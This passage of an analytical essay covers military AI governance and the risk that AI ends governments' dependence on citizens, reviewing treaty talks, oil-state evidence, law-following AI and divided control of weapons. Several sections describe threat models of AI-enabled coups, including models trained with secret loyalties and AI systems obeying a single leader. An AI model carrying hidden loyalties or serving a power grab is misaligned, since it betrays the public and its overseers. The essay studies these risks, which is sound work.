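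A treaty of this kind might not cover the system that lists 300 targets a day. The experts' draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers only weapons that can engage a target without human intervention, so it would not cover software that only passes a list to an officer. However, the chair stated on record in September that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. If the army connected the software to armed drones and could switch off the officer's approval, the whole system would probably count as an autonomous weapon.

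### Declarations and leaders' promises

Non-binding texts cover more of military AI than the Geneva talks do. The political declaration that the United States launched in 2023, which more than 50 states have endorsed, applies to military AI in general, including weapons. Under it, states should review military AI for legality, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train staff to resist automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version omitted this.

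The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits on responsible military AI in the same year. The United States and China endorsed the first summit's general call for responsible use. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states, but not China, supported a "blueprint" that kept humans responsible for the use of AI and in control of nuclear weapons decisions. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

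The UN General Assembly has passed non-binding resolutions on military AI. Its 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons warned of an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict, and set up informal consultations. It did not order treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, opposed them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). Another resolution that year, on military AI more broadly, affirmed that international law applies to these systems at every stage of their life. They would include software that recommends targets.

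These texts may still influence what the binding rules require. If dozens of armies train their officers to question a machine's output, another army will find it harder to argue that such training was not feasible.

The two leading AI powers have said less jointly, and their accounts differ. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

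A government could claim to keep AI under human control if a general can switch it off. Bessent's wording seems to require a person in each decision, though an officer who approves a target in five minutes would arguably satisfy it. After an earlier summit in September, the United States had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. The dialogue and the channel could be more useful than either phrase if officials use them.

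The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, but it cannot make law. *Business Quarter* reported in December that Burnham had also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. British residents may therefore have to wait for a duty they can enforce until governments have agreed on non-binding principles.

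### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the other parties in September that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that each state should decide how to keep control of its own. The United States wanted more work on how existing rules apply.

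Russia has an interest in arguing that no new treaty is needed, but the argument has some merit. The rules of war have applied to bombers, missiles and remotely piloted drones without a new treaty for each. An army already violates the rule of precaution if it gives its officers five minutes for a decision that needs thirty when it could easily slow down. Human control also does not guarantee restraint. KPBS reports a UN figure that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, and people were controlling those drones.

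Supporters of a treaty argue that the existing rules are too general to prevent much. Austria warned in September of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". For example, two armies could both promise feasible precautions, but one might fully check every target while the other only glanced at a screen. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls for a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others before armies depend on them.

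Some of the disagreement is moral. Hinds told KPBS that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is wrong, however good the technology becomes. If she is right, existing law falls short even when a machine distinguishes soldiers from civilians perfectly, because no current rule requires a human to decide. A government that cares only about limiting civilian deaths will not be persuaded, and might prefer the machine.

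Existing law is good enough to judge the army with three officers after the fact, but it gives commanders too little guidance beforehand. A treaty could fix that by setting out what an officer must see and do before approving a target. It would create a duty the public could enforce only if it also required states to change their own law. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly does this by requiring its parties to criminalize violations at home and admit international inspectors. The Geneva mandate does not require either measure.

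### Verification and the risk of going first

Inspectors could check many nuclear agreements by measuring objects. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable measurement can show what an AI system will do.

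Two physically identical drones could run different software, one needing an officer's approval to attack and the other able to attack without it. An inspector who read the code could not be sure that the army would still be using it the next day. Governments are also unlikely to hand over the code. In September, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data.

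A rule about conduct is easier to check than a ban on a capability. Strikes leave damage and witnesses, and an army can record who approved each target and how long they took. Investigators could later compare those records with the damage and witness accounts, if the army shared its records unaltered. Fujimoto and Benz also recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. The United States proposed a similar measure in Geneva, a voluntary exchange of information about how states apply the law to autonomous weapons.

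Weak verification strengthens the objection that a state puts itself at a disadvantage when it alone accepts limits. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because Russia had never joined it and they feared an invasion. They had complied for years with no sign that Russia would join.

The law already rejects the objection that a state should not have to obey limits its enemies ignore, at least for the basic protection of civilians. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may often suspend a treaty that the other side has seriously broken, but not the parts of humanitarian treaties that protect people. An army may not bomb schools even if its enemy does. The objection has more force against new limits, such as a ban on attacks without an officer's approval, because a state that accepted one might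 lose drones whenever the enemy jammed their radio links.

Patell and Guest, who argue for American restraint, point out that a promise need not be perfectly believable. A rival unsure whether America could or would destroy it may need only a little more confidence to refrain from attacking first. A partly believable promise helps with fears about overwhelming power in the future, but it helps less with a commander who is losing drones now.

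Many states that joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological weapons compromised by reserving the right to use them if an enemy did so first. A state could similarly promise to have an officer approve every strike as long as its enemy did the same. This condition would be harder to apply than the one on poison gas, because a state usually can't tell from an attack whether an officer approved it.

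## Whether governments will still depend on their citizens

Even a government that no court can hold to account needs people to pay taxes, do the country's work, fight its wars and carry out its orders. Hobbes thought this need would protect subjects. Several writers now argue that AI could end that need.

### What people can withhold

In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. He needed soldiers willing to drag the legislators out, but many carried out their orders half-heartedly. Crowds also got in the soldiers' way, and within three hours enough legislators had got inside to vote against martial law.

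*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes several kinds of cooperation that states need. A government funded by taxes on its people's work collects more when they are healthy, skilled and employed, so it has a reason to pay for schools even if it doesn't care about the pupils. If AI did most of the work, most of the revenue would come from the companies that run it.

Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup. Autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints. Officials use discretion when they apply a rule, whereas software could apply it the same way every time. People can revolt as a last resort, but a state that used AI to read everyone's messages might arrest the organisers before the first march.

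Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens partly because they relied on them. A state that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

So far, governments have mostly used AI to assist their staff rather than replace them. People who use the Pentagon's Maven system, for example, could in principle still refuse an order. The argument that AI will make governments less dependent on their citizens is a forecast about much more capable AI in much wider use.

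### Three accounts of how the dependence could end

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments could stop depending on their citizens without anyone intending it. A tax office automates to save money, an army buys drones because a neighbouring country has them, and ministers ask a model to draft laws because it is quicker. Each decision may be sensible, but together they leave citizens with little they could withhold that the state still needs. People might stay prosperous and keep voting while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws meant. In the worst case, the state would come to treat its people as a security risk.

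Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies invest in people because people generate taxes and profits or can threaten the powerful. Once the income comes from AI, schools and hospitals no longer pay for themselves, and leaders lose a reason to provide them. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their populations. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and people have to extract it.

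*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a deliberate seizure of power. Seizing power has always required many helpers, and AI could do their work. A head of state might fill the army with AI systems that openly obey one person. A company's leaders might train a secret loyalty into models that the government later buys. A small group might keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and persuade. This could happen in a country where nearly everyone still has a job and pays tax.

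| Account | Who must intend the outcome | What changes | Main remedies proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Nobody | Institutions replace people because AI is cheaper or better | Measure human influence, require human oversight of critical decisions, coordinate between countries |
| Drago and Laine | Nobody, though leaders follow their interests | Revenue comes from AI instead of people | Spread AI widely so that people stay economically useful |
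| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | A small group | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers and officials | Audit models for hidden loyalties and divide control of them |

A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. If a country guaranteed everyone an income, nobody would starve when wages fell, but a general who controlled ten thousand drones could still take over.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in gradual scenarios, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption needs defending, because a slow loss gives people time to object, and AI already influenced many votes in the American elections of November 2026. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a country that holds back may fall behind those that don't, so the most powerful economies could end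 up in the states whose people have the least influence. Their reply assumes that holding back puts a country at a disadvantage against its rivals, which is true of some kinds of AI and doubtful for others.

### A government that stops living on wages

Suppose a government raises 100 billion a year, 60 billion of it from taxes on wages. AI then takes over much of the country's work, and the share of revenue from wage taxes falls to 10%. That could happen because wages collapse while total revenue stays the same, or because wages hold steady while AI makes the country so rich that revenue grows sixfold.

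| In billions | Before AI | Wages collapse | Wages hold steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| Taxes on wages | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Loss from a strike that cuts the year's wages by a tenth | 6 (6% of revenue) | 1 (1%) | 6 (1%) |
| Extra tax from training that costs 2 and raises wages by 5% | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |

Strikers lose most of their leverage in both futures, because the government can easily do without 1% of its revenue. The training scheme stops paying for itself only if wages collapse. Drago and Laine treat the loss of leverage and the loss of a reason to invest in people as parts of one process, but a falling share of revenue causes only the loss of leverage. The reason to invest disappears when wages themselves fall, which Drago and Laine also expect. They cite economic modelling in which wages plummet as AI takes over more tasks, though in one variant, where some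 tasks are hard to automate, wages fall sharply and then recover.

The example also assumes that the government can tax AI successfully, which may be difficult. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country where much of the profit from AI goes abroad as licence fees. In the model, ordinary corporate tax reaches almost none of that profit in the long run. A tax on robots is easy to collect because robots stay where they work, but it falls on the less profitable part of automation. Only a levy on AI companies' revenue, or a tax withheld from the licence fees, reaches the main profits.

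A country that imported its AI and taxed it ineffectively would lose revenue from wage taxes and gain little to replace it. Its government would be poor and would still depend on anyone at home with money to tax. The revenue argument therefore applies best to states that are home to the largest AI companies or can tax foreign ones effectively.

### The evidence from oil states

Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a government that gets most of its income from a resource and little from taxing its people. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether oil makes such governments less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He compared each state's reliance on oil exports with its score five years later on a democracy index from 0 to 10. He allowed for income, religion, membership of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, and the state's earlier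 score. A state as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower because of that reliance.

Ross also tested the explanation that matters most for AI, that people who pay little tax demand little say in government. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic. But when he allowed for this, oil's estimated effect on democracy fell by only 17%, so taxation seems to explain a modest part of it. Oil money can also buy supporters and pay for police. Because Ross's measure included taxes on company profits, it would class a government funded by corporate tax on a few AI companies as an ordinary tax state. His result is therefore weak evidence about what such a government would do.

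Ross reports a more serious problem in a footnote. The effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used a method that compares each country only with itself over time. Oil states may have been less democratic because of other lasting factors, such as their history.

In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse. According to *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014), Haber and Menaldo collected data going back to 1800 and followed countries over time, which controls for lasting differences between them. They also looked at 53 states that relied on resources and judged that at most eight might have suffered politically.

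Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil income moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments nationalising their oil industries in the 1970s and beginning to keep profits that had gone to foreign companies. They also object that Haber and Menaldo counted oil states that grew more democratic as evidence against a curse, although other states had progressed much further.

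The reply is convincing about recent decades. The break it identifies has a plausible cause, and the result holds for any break between 1982 and 1990, although people who look for a break in a long series can usually find one. The reply also suggests that an AI curse would depend on who keeps the profits. As long as AI companies keep most of them, the better comparison is with oil before the 1970s, when oil companies benefited most.

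Most of this research asks why dictatorships last, whereas Drago and Laine also fear for democracies. The evidence from oil is more reassuring about democracies. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) finds that windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner) notes that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource revenues helped them to industrialise, and that oil arguably financed decades of democracy in Venezuela. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review, finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments more durable. If AI revenue works similarly, it is more likely to prolong one-party rule in China than to end elections in Germany.

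Drago and Laine suggest watching for when a state's revenue starts to look like an oil producer's. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. But an oil-like revenue mix is a poor warning sign, since Norway has one of the world's healthiest democracies. Drago and Laine answer that Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, and that few countries could copy it. However, many of the countries likely to earn the most from AI also have old democratic institutions.

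They also cite two dictatorships with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea cut infant deaths only from 263 to 109, and most of its people stayed very poor. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models, overlooks this difference when it lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

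The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers like Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. If that is right, Omanis' ability to revolt protected them even after their government stopped needing their taxes. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could then be more dangerous than any change in who pays tax, because they could take that ability away.

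### Whether votes and refusals would be enough

A vote counts the same whatever the voter earns. Most pensioners have stopped working, pay little tax on wages and will never serve in the army, yet elected governments generally look after them. Courts also enforce the rights of people who pay no tax. These facts are strong evidence against the claim that governments care only about economically useful people.

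But pensioners depend on other people to enforce the results of their votes. An election restrains a president only if he leaves office when he loses, and a president who tries to stay needs the support of officials and soldiers. If Yoon had commanded drones that could clear the chamber without soldiers, the legislators might never have voted to end martial law.

Officials and soldiers can still refuse orders, and AI won't replace them all at once. Drones need repairs, and a few hundred engineers might ground them by walking out. But a would-be dictator would find it far easier to bribe or threaten a few hundred engineers than an army of conscripts. Refusal will remain a check on the government only if enough people hold jobs where it could stop an order, however many the government employs overall.

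### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If machines replace soldiers and officials, engineers might design the machines to refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law, even when breaking it would serve the person giving them orders. The agents would have legal duties without gaining the rights of a person. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a government should verify that AI agents obey the law before it gives them any of its power.

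The proposal would preserve a valuable check on unlawful orders. If a president ordered law-following drones to fire on peaceful protesters, every drone would refuse, whereas human soldiers might obey. The proposal also fits the contracts that the Pentagon wants, because a model that refuses only unlawful orders is still available for all lawful uses. But a supplier might hesitate to build such a model after the D.C. Circuit's ruling that a developer "manipulates" a model by training it to refuse tasks.

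Many cases are less clear than firing on protesters. South Korea's Constitutional Court took until April 2025 to rule that Yoon's declaration of martial law had violated the constitution. A machine guarding parliament would have had only minutes to decide whether to obey. If it accepted the opinion of the president's lawyers, it would hardly restrain him, and if it relied on its own reading, the company that trained it would in effect be acting as a court. A sensibly designed machine might refuse clearly unlawful orders and refer doubtful ones to a judge or another official, though this would cause some delay.

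Law-following AI also can't create duties that aren't in the law. If an agency told such a model to profile a whole city from purchased phone records, the model would probably comply, because American law seems to allow it.

The technical difficulties may be greater. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that the threat of punishment may not deter AI agents, whose motives may differ greatly from those of people or companies. Developers may also be reluctant to build in penalties that would cost them business. The paper therefore considers agents that, like conscientious citizens, accept the law as a reason to act and comply even without sanctions. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) questions whether developers can build such agents with current techniques. A government with its own copy of a model could also retrain it to stop refusing, and if the model were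 classified, outsiders might never know.

O'Keefe and colleagues call their proposal only a first step. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records their ideas without trying to state a consensus. At best, governments will be deploying AI agents while researchers are still working out how to make those agents obey the law.

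### Several independent controllers

Another substitute for soldiers' ability to refuse orders is to divide control of a state's AI systems so that nobody can command them all alone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend this for military AI. They also recommend buying from more than one developer, so that a single secret loyalty cannot spread through the whole force. NSPM-11 already directs American agencies to use a range of suppliers. But one president controls all those agencies, so the rule does more to prevent dependence on any one company than to prevent a coup.

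Suppose, for illustration, that three officials each hold a key to an army's autonomous weapons, and each independently has a 30% chance of approving an unlawful order. If the weapons need all three keys, the chance that the order goes through is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If any two keys are enough, the chance rises to about 22%.

Requiring all three keys makes it harder to act in an emergency. If each official is reachable 95% of the time, all three are reachable only 86% of the time, but at least two are reachable more than 99% of the time. A country might reasonably require two keys if it fears invasion, or three if it mainly fears its own president.

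The calculation depends on the officials deciding independently. If the president appoints all three for their loyalty, they will probably approve or refuse together, and the real risk could be close to 30% however many keys there are. A legislature could appoint one of them and a court another, but both would then share responsibility for military operations, which judges in particular tend to avoid.

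### Citizens' shares in AI income

People who lose their wages to AI might still own part of it. Many already own shares in AI companies through their pension funds, and Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian. Ownership would support people financially, and if it were widespread enough, it might also preserve their influence.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that wealth alone would preserve power. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution rich and lost much of its power to entrepreneurs. They also see a danger in payments from the state. Even if the payments solved an economic problem, people who once funded the government would depend on it for their income, which would give it leverage over them.

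The proposals of 2026 face this danger to different degrees. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) suggests a surcharge on large companies' unusually high AI profits. The government would return the revenue to workers through tax credits or lower payroll taxes. This suits a period when AI is pushing down wages, but a credit tied to work would reach few people if most jobs disappeared. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) proposes social automation funds.

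*Position* urges governments to tax the use of AI models soon, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The timing makes sense, since people have more bargaining power while the state still needs their work. But the tax would give the government revenue that doesn't depend on its people, and a later legislature could keep the tax while cutting what it funds.

Alaska has already had a dispute of this kind. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend. A state senator and two former senators sued, and in 2017 Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that the dividend has to compete for funding like other state spending. In Hohfeld's terms, Alaskans had no immunity against the cut. They could still punish politicians for it at elections, and the size of the dividend has been a central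 issue in the state's politics ever since.

A share that each person owned outright would be harder to take away than a yearly payment, because courts protect property and a government usually has to pay for what it seizes. But people can sell shares, and after a generation a few families might own most of them. A ban on selling would prevent that but give people less control over what they own.

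Drago and Laine would rather keep people productive than pay them for being replaced. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more capable, and later to give everyone AI systems that answer to their user. People could then still earn money, and could still withhold their work. But by Drago and Laine's own account of automation, a company will dismiss its staff if the AI does better work without them. A government could subsidise tools that keep people involved, but if those tools were less efficient, it would be accepting a disadvantage that its rivals might not.
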